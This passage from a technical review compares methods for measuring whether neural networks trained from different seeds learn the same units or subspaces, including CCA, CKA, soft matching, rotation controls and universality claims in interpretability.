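1. Subtract each unit's average activation.
2. Replace each network's units with weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance.
3. Correlate every sum from one network with every sum from the other, which gives a table like the one for individual units.
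4. Rotate each network's set of sums until every entry off the table's diagonal is zero.

The diagonal now contains the canonical correlations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from highest to lowest. Mixing a layer's units by any invertible matrix leaves these values unchanged, because the mixed units give the same set of weighted sums as the originals.

Because of step 2, CCA counts minor directions as much as major ones. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that both contain it. The additional 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other. CCA gives the same result for both.

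Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore begins by finding the directions along which each layer varies most, and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to these directions. If *c* canonical correlations result, the score is their plain average,

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\sigma_i .$$

For two runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, SVCCA gave high similarity in the first and last layers and lower similarity in the middle. Raghu and colleagues consider this support for the 2015 results. The decline from the early layers to the middle ones supports those results, but Li and colleagues published no matches beyond conv5 that could confirm the rise near the output.

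Two runs can share only a few directions, and those few can be enough to preserve nearly all of a network's accuracy. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, Raghu and colleagues kept only the top 25 SVCCA directions and lost almost no accuracy. They infer that each direction is spread over at least five units on average, because keeping the 100 units most closely related to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves.

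### Weighting the important directions

Morcos and colleagues argue that a plain average of the canonical correlations still underestimates similarity, because it counts every retained direction equally. They compared each layer during training with its final state. Many of the correlations were still changing after accuracy had levelled off, so the corresponding directions probably contributed little to performance.

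Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's original activations. If $h_i$ is the activation vector of the *i*-th direction in one network and $z_j$ that of its unit *j*, the score is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\sigma_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle| ,$$

with weights that add up to 1. Morcos and colleagues report the distance, which is 1 minus this score. For convolutional layers, they first averaged each unit's activations over all positions, so their comparison ignores where in the image a unit responds.

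Morcos, Raghu and Bengio used PWCCA to compare networks that generalize with networks that memorize. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the same randomly shuffled labels. Both groups fitted their training images almost perfectly. In the early layers, similarity within each group was about the same. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were clearly more similar to one another than the memorizing networks were. A memorizing network was no closer to another memorizing network than to a generalizing one.

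This experiment also shows that similar outputs, which Wang and colleagues gave as the reason for similarity near the output, cannot fully explain the greater agreement among generalizing networks. The memorizing networks also had nearly identical outputs on the training images, but their later hidden layers agreed less. Morcos and colleagues still describe the solutions in the generalizing networks' later layers as quite diverse.

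Wider networks also agreed more than narrow ones. Across pairs of networks of different widths, the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. Width affected both quantities, so the correlation does not show that agreement makes a network accurate.

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different seeds and learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates. The similarity between two runs may therefore depend on the training settings as well as the architecture and data.

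### A shared geometry up to rotation

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, allowed only rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances and angles between the activation patterns that different images produce. They proved that two networks give the same table of similarities between images exactly when such a transformation relates their activations.

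They borrowed a method from brain imaging, the shared response model, which neuroscientists use to align the brain responses of different people. If $X_i$ contains the activations of network *i*, with one row per unit and one column per image, the method finds a shared pattern *S* and a matrix $W_i$ for each network that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert X_i - W_i S \rVert_F^2 , \qquad W_i^{\top} W_i = I .$$

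The expression on the left is the total squared error. The condition on the right prevents $W_i$ from stretching some directions of the shared pattern more than others.

Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet18s on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the alignment on one set of images and measured it on another. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared pattern explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR-10 and 89% for CIFAR-100. It explained less in their early layers and in ResNet18. Their conclusion that different networks have the same geometry therefore fits the last hidden layer of the small networks best.

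A rotation can mix every unit with every other, so two networks can share this geometry without having a single unit in common.

### How much the transformation matters

The two pairs of units from the beginning of this report show how much the result depends on the transformation. One network has units with activations *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the other has *v*₁ = *u*₁ + *u*₂ and *v*₂ = *u*₁ + 3*u*₂. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance.

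The best one-to-one matching pairs *u*₁ with *v*₁ at a correlation of 0.71 and *u*₂ with *v*₂ at 0.95, for an average of 0.83. The best rotation and common change of scale explain 67% of the variance of *v*₁ and *v*₂. Allowing any linear map makes a perfect fit possible, so both canonical correlations are 1, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ together form an exact subspace match with *v*₁ and *v*₂.

A reordering of units is a special case of a rotation or reflection, which is a special case of an invertible linear map. All else being equal, a comparison that allows more transformations will show at least as much agreement. This helps to explain why Li and colleagues found few matching units in layers that Lenc and Vedaldi could stitch together. It cannot explain why Wang and colleagues, who allowed weighted sums of units, reported the least agreement.

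### The thresholds of 2015 and 2018

Wang and colleagues' test was much stricter about errors. Consider two units, each with its average subtracted, whose activations have a correlation of *r*. The error of the best prediction of one from the other, relative to the length of the activation vector, is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{1 - r^2} .$$

| Correlation *r* | Variance explained | Smallest ε at which the pair matches |
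|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 0.71 |
| 0.87 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 91% | 0.30 |

The top row shows Li and colleagues' threshold, and the bottom row shows the 2018 tolerance of 0.3. The average correlation in conv1 under semi-matching was 0.70, and a pair with that correlation would fail the 2018 test even at ε = 0.5.

Combining several units does not reduce the error enough for a typical unit to pass at ε = 0.3. Li and colleagues' best mapping explained 68% of the variance in conv1, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.57. They had not trained their mappings fully, so the true figure may be higher, but passing would require 91%. The same pair of networks could therefore have many similar units in conv1, as Li and colleagues reported, and still score low on Wang and colleagues' test.

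The conversion is only approximate, because Wang and colleagues do not describe subtracting the averages from their activation vectors. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their averages are usually above zero, which makes any two vectors point in more similar directions. If two units each have an average equal to their standard deviation, the cosine between their vectors is (1 + *r*)/2. A correlation of 0.91 is then enough for a match at ε = 0.3, and two uncorrelated units would match at ε = 0.87. Leaving the averages in therefore makes it easier for such a pair to match, so it cannot explain the low scores.

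### Counting units or counting variance

The same errors can also produce very different scores, depending on how a study combines them. Suppose a layer has 100 units. Twenty each have a variance of 10, and the other network predicts 95% of it. The remaining 80 each have a variance of 0.1, and the other network predicts 20% of it.

The agreement is 92% when measured as a share of the layer's total variance, but 35% when averaged over units. At most 20% of the units can be in the maximum match at a tolerance of 0.3, because each unit has to meet the tolerance separately.

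Lu and colleagues measured agreement as a share of total variance. Li and colleagues rescaled every unit to equal variance before fitting their mappings, and Wang and colleagues counted the units that passed an error threshold, ε. Lu and colleagues' 91% agreement in the last layer would correspond to ε = 0.3 if the error were spread evenly over the units, but it need not be. Many low-variance units could fail the threshold with little effect on the total variance explained.

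The choice of weighting may also explain why the studies found different trends with depth. Li and colleagues found the best matches in conv1, while in Lu and colleagues' small networks the alignment improved towards the output. In the last hidden layer of a good classifier, images of the same class tend to have similar activations, so much of the variance may lie along the few directions that separate the classes. Two runs that share those directions can score highly on a variance-weighted measure even if most of their units differ.

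### Kornblith and colleagues' criticism

Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 that measures such as CCA discard too much information. Networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on the directions along which their activations vary most, but CCA gives these directions no more weight than minor ones. Scale also affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They concluded that a measure should be unaffected by rotations and uniform rescaling, but not by every invertible linear map.

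They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the networks' tables of similarities between images. If *X* and *Y* contain the activations of the two layers, with one row per image, one column per unit and the averages subtracted, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F} .$$

CKA's numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Directions with more variance count for more, as in Lu and colleagues' comparison. In the example with *u*₁, *u*₂, *v*₁ and *v*₂, CKA is 0.73, while CCA gives a perfect score.

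To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position.

| Measure | Corresponding layer identified |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
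| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA was not consistently better on transformers trained to translate English into German, where every measure did reasonably well and linear CKA sometimes did worse than the versions of CCA. The test also measures only whether the corresponding layer scores higher than the others, which can happen even if all the scores are low.

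Kornblith and colleagues discuss unit matching and maximum match only briefly, noting that the maximum matches are very small in intermediate layers. They included neither method in their test. Their main objection to CCA does not apply to matching individual units, because mixing the units changes those matches.

They reject mutual information, which Li and colleagues had used as a check on correlation. Invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so in a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers has the same mutual information. This is a good objection to using it to compare whole layers, but it has less force against Li and colleagues, who compared single units, because one unit usually contains only a small part of the information in its layer.

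### Criticism of CKA

*Dogs aren't Cars*, an entry in a challenge at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When the images cover many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, so any two competent classifiers look alike. In the paper's comparison, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed differences between architectures that did not show up with the full set.

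This criticism may matter less for networks that differ only in their seed. Kornblith and colleagues calculated CKA within each CIFAR-10 class, so that differences between classes could not contribute, and got values similar to those for all the images together. Their networks shared an architecture, whereas *Dogs aren’t Cars* compares networks with different architectures.

Any measure that gives a single score for a whole set of images also hides which images the networks agree on. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) points this out and proposes scoring each image separately.

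CKA can also be too strict. Yamins and Nayebi show that equivalent networks can have a CKA below 1, because rescaling or duplicating units changes the score. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and an equivalent network has the same units but with one at three times the scale. Each unit still has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart, but CKA falls to 0.78.

Bansal and colleagues report that CKA between networks trained from different seeds varied with the architecture and could be as low as 0, even though the same networks could be stitched together with little loss. They note that adding 1000 random, useless features to a layer would lower its CKA, but a stitching layer could ignore them. Two networks can therefore be compatible despite a low CKA, though successful stitching does not show that their units match.

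Wide networks agree with each other more than narrow ones do, whether measured with CCA or CKA. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between runs also rises with width, approaching 1 in the widest networks. It approaches 1 at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Allowed transformation | What the study averaged or thresholded | Result for networks from different seeds |
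|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching | Reordering and rescaling units | Correlation per unit, with a threshold of 0.5 | Many matches in conv1, few in conv4 |
| Sparse mapping | Weighted sums of a few units | Squared error, with every unit at equal variance | Fairly good predictions in conv1, poor ones in later layers |
| Maximum match | Weighted sums within matching groups | Share of units with an error below ε | Almost no similarity in most convolutional layers |
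| Stitching | A linear layer trained on the labels | Classification error of the combined network | Early layers usable by another run at a small cost in accuracy |
| SVCCA | Any linear map of the retained directions | Plain average of canonical correlations | First and last layers similar, middle layers less so |
| PWCCA | Any linear map, with weights based on the original units | Weighted average of canonical correlations | More agreement in wide networks and in those that generalize |
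| Shared response model | Rotation or reflection | Share of total variance explained | About 90% in the last hidden layer of small networks, less elsewhere |
| Linear CKA | Rotation or reflection and a common rescaling | Squared covariances, which favour directions with high variance | Corresponding layers nearly always identifiable, but scores vary with architecture |

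## Do the matches depend on individual units, or would any axes match as well?

If two networks share a subspace, some of their units will correlate even when both sets of axes are arbitrary, because among hundreds of axes a few will lie close together by chance. A match is therefore evidence about an individual unit only if it is closer than the matches found after randomly rotating the same layer's axes. Li and colleagues did not run this control.

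### How closely arbitrary axes match

Suppose two layers of 96 units span the same space, vary equally in every direction, and differ by a random rotation. The correlation between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√96, or about 0.10. A unit's best match among the 96 has a correlation of about 0.25, and in a layer of 384 units this falls to about 0.15. The average semi-matching correlations reported in 2015 were far higher, at 0.70 in conv1 and 0.37 in conv4.

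Real layers vary much more in some directions than in others, which raises the correlations expected by chance. If the units of both networks were random mixtures of only ten equally strong directions, the correlations between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the best match among 96 candidates would correlate at about 0.7, the same as the conv1 average. The 2015 correlations alone therefore cannot show how much of the matching depends on the units.

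Rotating one layer and matching again directly measures the chance level, because a rotation changes the layer's axes but preserves its subspace and total variance. CCA and CKA cannot test whether the matches depend on individual units, because they give the same score before and after a rotation.

### The dispute over random directions

There was already some evidence before 2015 that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images *x* with the highest value of $\phi(x) \cdot v$, where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's list of activations and *v* picks out either one unit or a random weighted sum of units. In AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for random sums seemed to have as much in common with one another as those for single units. Szegedy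 and colleagues concluded that meaning resides in the space of activations as a whole and not in its individual axes.

Szegedy and colleagues judged a few images per direction by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For each unit, they marked the image regions that produced its highest 0.5% of activations. They then compared the marked region *M* with the labelled region *L* of each concept, using the ratio

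$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|} .$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

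"Network Dissection" (2017) rotated the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, because reversing it before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both. They also retrained the fully connected layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations. Its accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

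These experiments also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, a weighted sum of units had convincing top images but overlapped less with the labelled regions over the whole dataset. A direction can therefore look meaningful in its top images but be less consistent across the rest.

Network Dissection, however, compares units with human concepts and not with units in another network, so it can't show whether two networks' units correspond. Bau and colleagues trained three more AlexNets from other random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors, which they considered consistent with the convergent learning that Li and colleagues had reported. But two networks can have the same number of detectors for different concepts, and even two dog detectors may respond to different dogs.

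### Soft matching and the advantage of wide layers

Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams made that comparison in *Soft Matching Distance*. They first needed a score that could compare layers of different widths, because one-to-one matching requires equal widths and semi-matching favours wide layers.

Soft matching treats the comparison as a transport problem. Each of the $N_x$ units in one layer holds a share $1/N_x$ of some material, and each of the $N_y$ units in the other must receive a share $1/N_y$. A unit may divide its share among several partners. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from unit *i* to unit *j*, and $c_{ij}$ is their correlation, the score is

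$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y} .$$

With equal widths, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show that semi-matching is biased toward networks with more units. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. Semi-matching gives X and Y a score of 0, but it gives each of them a score of 1 with Z.

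Under soft matching, each unit of X holds a third of the material, but its copy in Z can receive only a sixth. Half the material therefore goes to exact copies, with a correlation of 1, and the other half goes to unrelated units, with a correlation of 0. The score is 0.5 regardless of which network comes first.

The bias is a drawback only if the aim is to measure how similar two whole networks are. A score of 1 is correct if the question is only whether Z has a counterpart for every unit of X. Longon and colleagues defend semi-matching for networks of different sizes because it lets units in the larger one go unmatched. They also choose partners on one set of images and measure the correlations on another, so that chance matches do not inflate the score.

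### Rotating one network step by step

Khosla and Williams tested two hypotheses about networks trained from different seeds. The convergent basis hypothesis is that the networks arrive at similar axes. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that they share subspaces, but their axes are randomly rotated relative to each other.

They drew a random rotation *Q* and applied it to one network in stages, using the fractional powers

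$$Q^{\alpha} = \exp(\alpha \log Q), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

At α = 0 the layer keeps its own axes, and at α = 1 it has the random ones. After each stage, the soft-matching score was computed again, with partners chosen again. If the original axes were arbitrary, the score should stay about the same.

Khosla and Williams tested ResNet20s, small residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. In both an early and a late convolutional layer, the score fell steadily as α increased. It also fell when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, or networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The axes of separately trained networks were therefore more alike than expected by chance, though not identical.

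The effect of rotation is easy to see in the first layer. Khosla and Williams replaced the 64 conv1 kernels of an AlexNet with randomly rotated mixtures of them. Many of the original kernels are clear edge detectors, but hardly any of the mixtures are. This supports the view that the edge detectors matched in 2015 were real counterparts rather than units that happened to lie close together in a shared space.

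### Why ReLU could favour particular axes

In a network without nonlinearities, no set of axes is special, because the next layer can undo any rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) starts from this case and examines whether any basis of a real network would work equally well.

ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. If two units have activations (1, 0) on one image and (0, 1) on another, rotating these activations by 30° gives (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87). A ReLU layer cannot output the second pair because −0.50 is negative.

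Kapoor and colleagues turn this observation into a short proof. If a rotation or reflection *Q* maps every non-negative list of activations to another non-negative list, then *Q* has no negative entries. Any two of its rows are also at right angles, so the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. Since none of these products is negative, they must all be zero, which means no two rows have positive entries in the same column. Each column therefore has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1, so *Q* only reorders the units.

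The proof assumes that the activations cover all non-negative combinations, including cases where only one unit is active. If two units are always active together, with values such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), a small rotation keeps both values positive. The argument therefore applies best to layers whose units are often inactive.

Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged if something in the architecture encourages features to align with its axes, and they warn that the features may still not align. ReLU encourages this alignment, and the rotation control measures whether features aligned with the axes in the same way across separate training runs.

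### The 2025 comparison across layers

Kapoor and colleagues extended the control to larger networks and to every convolutional layer. They trained two copies each of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 from different seeds, on ImageNet and again on CIFAR-100. They used only the activation at the centre of each feature map, which made the calculations feasible. Using a randomly chosen position instead gave nearly the same results.

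They compared the networks with three kinds of mapping. Linear regression allows any weighted sum of units, Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, and permutation alignment allows only a reordering. For layers of different widths, they replaced the permutation with soft matching. They scored each mapping by the correlation between one network's activations and the mapped activations of the other, averaged over five splits of the images.

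Linear regression scored highest, Procrustes came close behind, and permutation was lowest. Most of what one network's layer could predict about the other's was thus available through a rotation alone, without stretching any direction. The permutation scores still exceeded the chance level in nearly every layer, as the rotation control showed. This table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores among the layers of the ImageNet networks:

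| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes | Excess of original over rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The percentages that Kapoor and colleagues describe as drops in alignment must be relative to the rotated score, because a positive score cannot drop by 202% and stay positive. The 202% therefore means that the original axes scored about three times as high as the random ones.

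The rotated scores show that a correlation can be misleading without a control. In one layer of ResNet50, arbitrary axes reached an average of 0.74, more than the best average in the 2015 study. A few dominant directions in that layer would explain this. In other layers, the original axes scored much higher than arbitrary ones, even though their scores were modest.

On CIFAR-100 the advantage was smaller, at most 64%, and in one layer of ResNet50 the rotation slightly raised the score. Kapoor and colleagues write that alignment decreased consistently, but this layer is an exception. They also found that rotation lowered the average score by about 15% for two ResNet50s trained without labels.

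Scores on all three measures were highest in the earliest layers and declined gradually towards the output. The 2015 match rates also fell from conv1 to conv4, but they partly recovered in conv5. That recovery was measured in one pair of AlexNets and may be peculiar to that pair or to the architecture. Kapoor and colleagues also write that scores in the deeper layers stay above 0.5, but this can be true only of the more flexible mappings, since the permutation scores fall as low as 0.20.

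Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the networks and by 494% in the second half, although the very first layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had found that untrained networks already match to some extent, which left open whether training makes networks less similar. At least by this measure, training made these networks more similar.

### Early convergence and unfamiliar images

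Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the Procrustes score through the first ten epochs (passes through the training images). Most of the eventual alignment appeared in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. They concluded that shared image statistics and architecture drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. The networks trained without labels followed the same course, which fits this explanation.

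The first epoch on ImageNet, however, includes 1.3 million labelled images, so a network can learn a good deal about the task during it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine when within the epoch the alignment arose. Because rotations leave the Procrustes score unchanged, these results show when the layers' geometry converged but not when their individual units did.

The same limitation applies to their test with unfamiliar images. They showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and objects with the texture of something else. The early layers of two networks aligned about as well as on ordinary photographs. The later layers aligned less well, especially on the sets that the networks classified worst.

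Li and colleagues calculated all their correlations on ordinary photographs. Their conv1 matches would probably hold up on other pictures, but matches in deeper layers might not.

### Letting units go unmatched

Soft matching requires every unit to use its full share, even if nothing in the other network resembles it. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, removed this requirement. Their version moves only a fraction *s* of the material:

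$$\sum_j P_{ij} \le \frac{1}{N_x}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} \le \frac{1}{N_y}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} = s .$$

In the invented example with units A, B and C in one network and a, b and c in the other, setting *s* to two thirds keeps the pairs A–a (0.95) and C–b (0.85) and leaves out B and c. This avoids the poor pair that a complete matching would require. But B still correlates with b at 0.80, so an unmatched unit may have a similar unit in the other network that was paired with a closer match.

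To choose *s*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla plot the cost of the matching against the fraction left out and take the point where the curve bends most sharply. They caution that the method fails when the curve has no clear bend.

A simulation compared two candidate networks with a reference network of 100 units. The first candidate had counterparts of all 100 reference units, plus 60 units of noise. The second had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference network. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.42 to 0.34, because the noise units lowered the first one's score, whereas partial matching scored the first higher, 0.72 to 0.65.

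They then compared two ResNet18s trained on ImageNet from different seeds, generating the image that would most activate each unit. The two images in a pair were nearly identical for units among the best-matched 10% and clearly different for units among the worst-matched 10%. These are selected examples, like the image patches of 2015, but the rotation control gives a broader result. Random rotation lowered the score in all convolutional layers at every matched fraction they tried, so the original axes matched better even when only the closest pairs were counted.

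### When linear agreement implies shared axes

Yamins and Nayebi offer a theoretical reason for networks to share axes. They prove that linear agreement between networks in two adjacent layers, measured before the nonlinearity, can force the units of the earlier layer to match.

The proof uses the bend that ReLU creates at zero. If one network feeds $z_1$ and $z_2$ into its ReLUs and another feeds in $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, the two layers are exact linear functions of each other before the ReLU. After it, the first network's response bends where $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 0$, and the second network's bends where $z_1 = -z_2$ or $z_1 = z_2$. No weighted sum of the first network's outputs can bend along the second network's lines. So if the next layers are linearly related, the bends, and therefore the axes, must coincide.

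A bend matters only if the images fall on both sides of it and the next layer uses the unit. Yamins and Nayebi therefore define $m$ as the smallest number of such units with which a network of the given architecture can solve the task to a given accuracy. In a layer of $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ must match. For example, if the task required 60 of the 96 units in conv1, at least 62.5% of the layer's units would have counterparts.

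The theorem's definition of a match is looser than that of Li and colleagues in that the scale factor can be negative, since ReLU(*z*) and ReLU(−*z*) bend at the same place. A unit that responds when the left pixel is brighter could therefore match one that responds when the right pixel is brighter, even though their activations are negatively correlated.

A second theorem starts from linear agreement in the final layer alone and shows, working backwards one layer at a time, that the units match throughout the network. It requires the stronger assumptions that each layer is minimal (roughly, its units compute distinct functions and none is redundant) and that the weights avoid a set of exceptional values. Randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in this set, but training does not choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could tend to produce these exceptional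 values.

For networks that agree only approximately, the guarantee weakens with distance from the output. If *e* is the error in the final layer *s*, and each step back to layer *r* can multiply the error by at most $L_\ell$, the fraction of units that match with accuracy θ is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r} ,$$

where $d_r$ is the width of layer *r*. If the error could triple at each of five steps, the product would be about 59,000, and even a small disagreement at the output would make the guarantee empty. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these constants for any real network.

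Yamins and Nayebi's theory fits the finding that original axes match better than rotated ones, but they also argue that the choice of similarity measure hardly matters on hard tasks. The 2025 results do not support this for ordinary image classifiers, whose permutation scores were lower than their Procrustes scores. Yamins and Nayebi could reply that these networks are not minimal or do not agree closely enough. They suspect that trained networks use a substantial share of their units, and propose testing this by removing units or retraining narrower layers.

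Kapoor and colleagues found that rotation did not significantly change the permutation scores of vision transformers, and suggested that the models' smoother nonlinearity, GeLU, leaves more freedom to rotate. Yamins and Nayebi point instead to the use of activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the network adds its output. No nonlinearity acts on the stream's axes individually. The theory predicts shared axes in the hidden units inside each block, which Kapoor and colleagues did not examine.

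*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that the original axes of language models carry information that rotation destroys, but that some other rotation would align the models better. Similarly, the units of the 2025 convolutional networks matched better than random axes did but worse than the best rotation.

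## How were these results used in claims about universality?

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of features, defined as directions in a layer's activations. A direction can be a single unit or a weighted sum of several. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of the network whose computation a person can follow. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks.

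Olah and colleagues treat universality and convergent learning as the same idea. They cite the 2015 study for finding that different networks can develop highly correlated neurons, and the SVCCA and CKA studies for finding similarity between whole layers. They call this work highly suggestive but not definitive.

Universality is a much broader claim than Li and colleagues tested. It covers different architectures and tasks, but they varied only the seed, and they did not compare the weights that connect one layer's features to the next. Features that recur between seeds might still disappear when the architecture changes, but a feature that fails to recur even between seeds is direct evidence against universality.

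*Zoom In* starts its argument from the first layer, where researchers widely accept that networks trained on natural images learn edge detectors. Olah and colleagues suggest that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would not be surprising for those features to recur too, and to connect in the same ways. The 2015 match rates directly test this extrapolation, and they fell from 83% in conv1 to 8% in conv4. *Zoom In* does not discuss that decline or cite the low similarity that Wang and colleagues reported in 2018.

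Universality could still hold despite the decline if later layers contain the same features but mix them differently across units. Longon and colleagues tested this explanation. Olah and colleagues give an example of such mixing from the image classifier InceptionV1. One layer has a unit that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A second training run could spread the same feature over different units.

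### Correlated but different

Two units can correlate strongly and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector in one network and a sophisticated dog body detector in another.

Suppose 12% of the images show dogs and another 4% show other furry animals. One unit outputs 1 for every furry animal, and the other outputs 1 only for dogs. Both output 0 otherwise. Their correlation is 0.85, far above the 2015 threshold of 0.5. More photographs of the same kind would not change this. To tell the two units apart, a researcher needs images on which they should disagree, such as a fur rug or a cat.

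The objection is weaker for conv1, where a unit's weights apply directly to the pixels, so a researcher can compare two kernels without relying on correlations. In deeper layers, what a unit detects also depends on all the layers before it.

Olah and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger test, in which researchers characterise several features in detail and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. To show that circuits recur, researchers would also need to trace the features through several layers of each model and find the same pattern of weights connecting them.

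Their own work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 shows how much a thorough characterisation involves. The images they generated to activate each unit strongly contained curves, as did the photographs that activated it most, in the expected orientation. Artificial curves activated the units only near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When they rotated a photograph, one detector's activation fell as the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They could also read a method for detecting curves from the weights, and they found that later layers used the units to build detectors for circles and spirals. They then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and its units behaved much like the originals.

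Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other, which helps them find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Olah and colleagues report that a couple of such low-level features also formed in models trained to recognise places instead of the ImageNet classes.

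Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet done enough work comparing models. They examined more architectures than Li and colleagues had in 2015 and identified features more carefully, but they looked at only two families of low-level features and did not count how many others failed to recur. Li and colleagues counted every unit in five layers but identified matches only by correlation. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was true but left open whether the two families were typical.

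### Some units, most units or the same subspaces?

Later researchers have cited the 2015 study for claims of different strength. The study supports some of them much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence from 2015 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some units recur | Nearly perfect counterparts among the best pairs in conv1 to conv3 | Correlated units may detect different things |
| Most units recur | Partners above 0.5 for 83% of units in conv1 and 63% in conv2 | Only a minority have such partners in conv3 to conv5 |
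| The same subspaces recur | Groups of units from both networks that help to predict one another | No measurement of how well each group reconstructs the other |

If most units recur across seeds, much of the layer's subspace must recur too, but much of the subspace can recur even when most units do not. Finding a few recurring units gives little evidence about the rest of the layer.

Li and colleagues' summary of their results can be read in more than one way. In their introduction, they write that "a core representation is shared" while some rare features appear in only one network. They list among their findings that some features recur reliably and others do not, and that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific basis vectors (the individual units) that span them. Taken literally, the last finding conflicts with the close one-to-one matches in conv1. It better describes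 the units that have no close partner.

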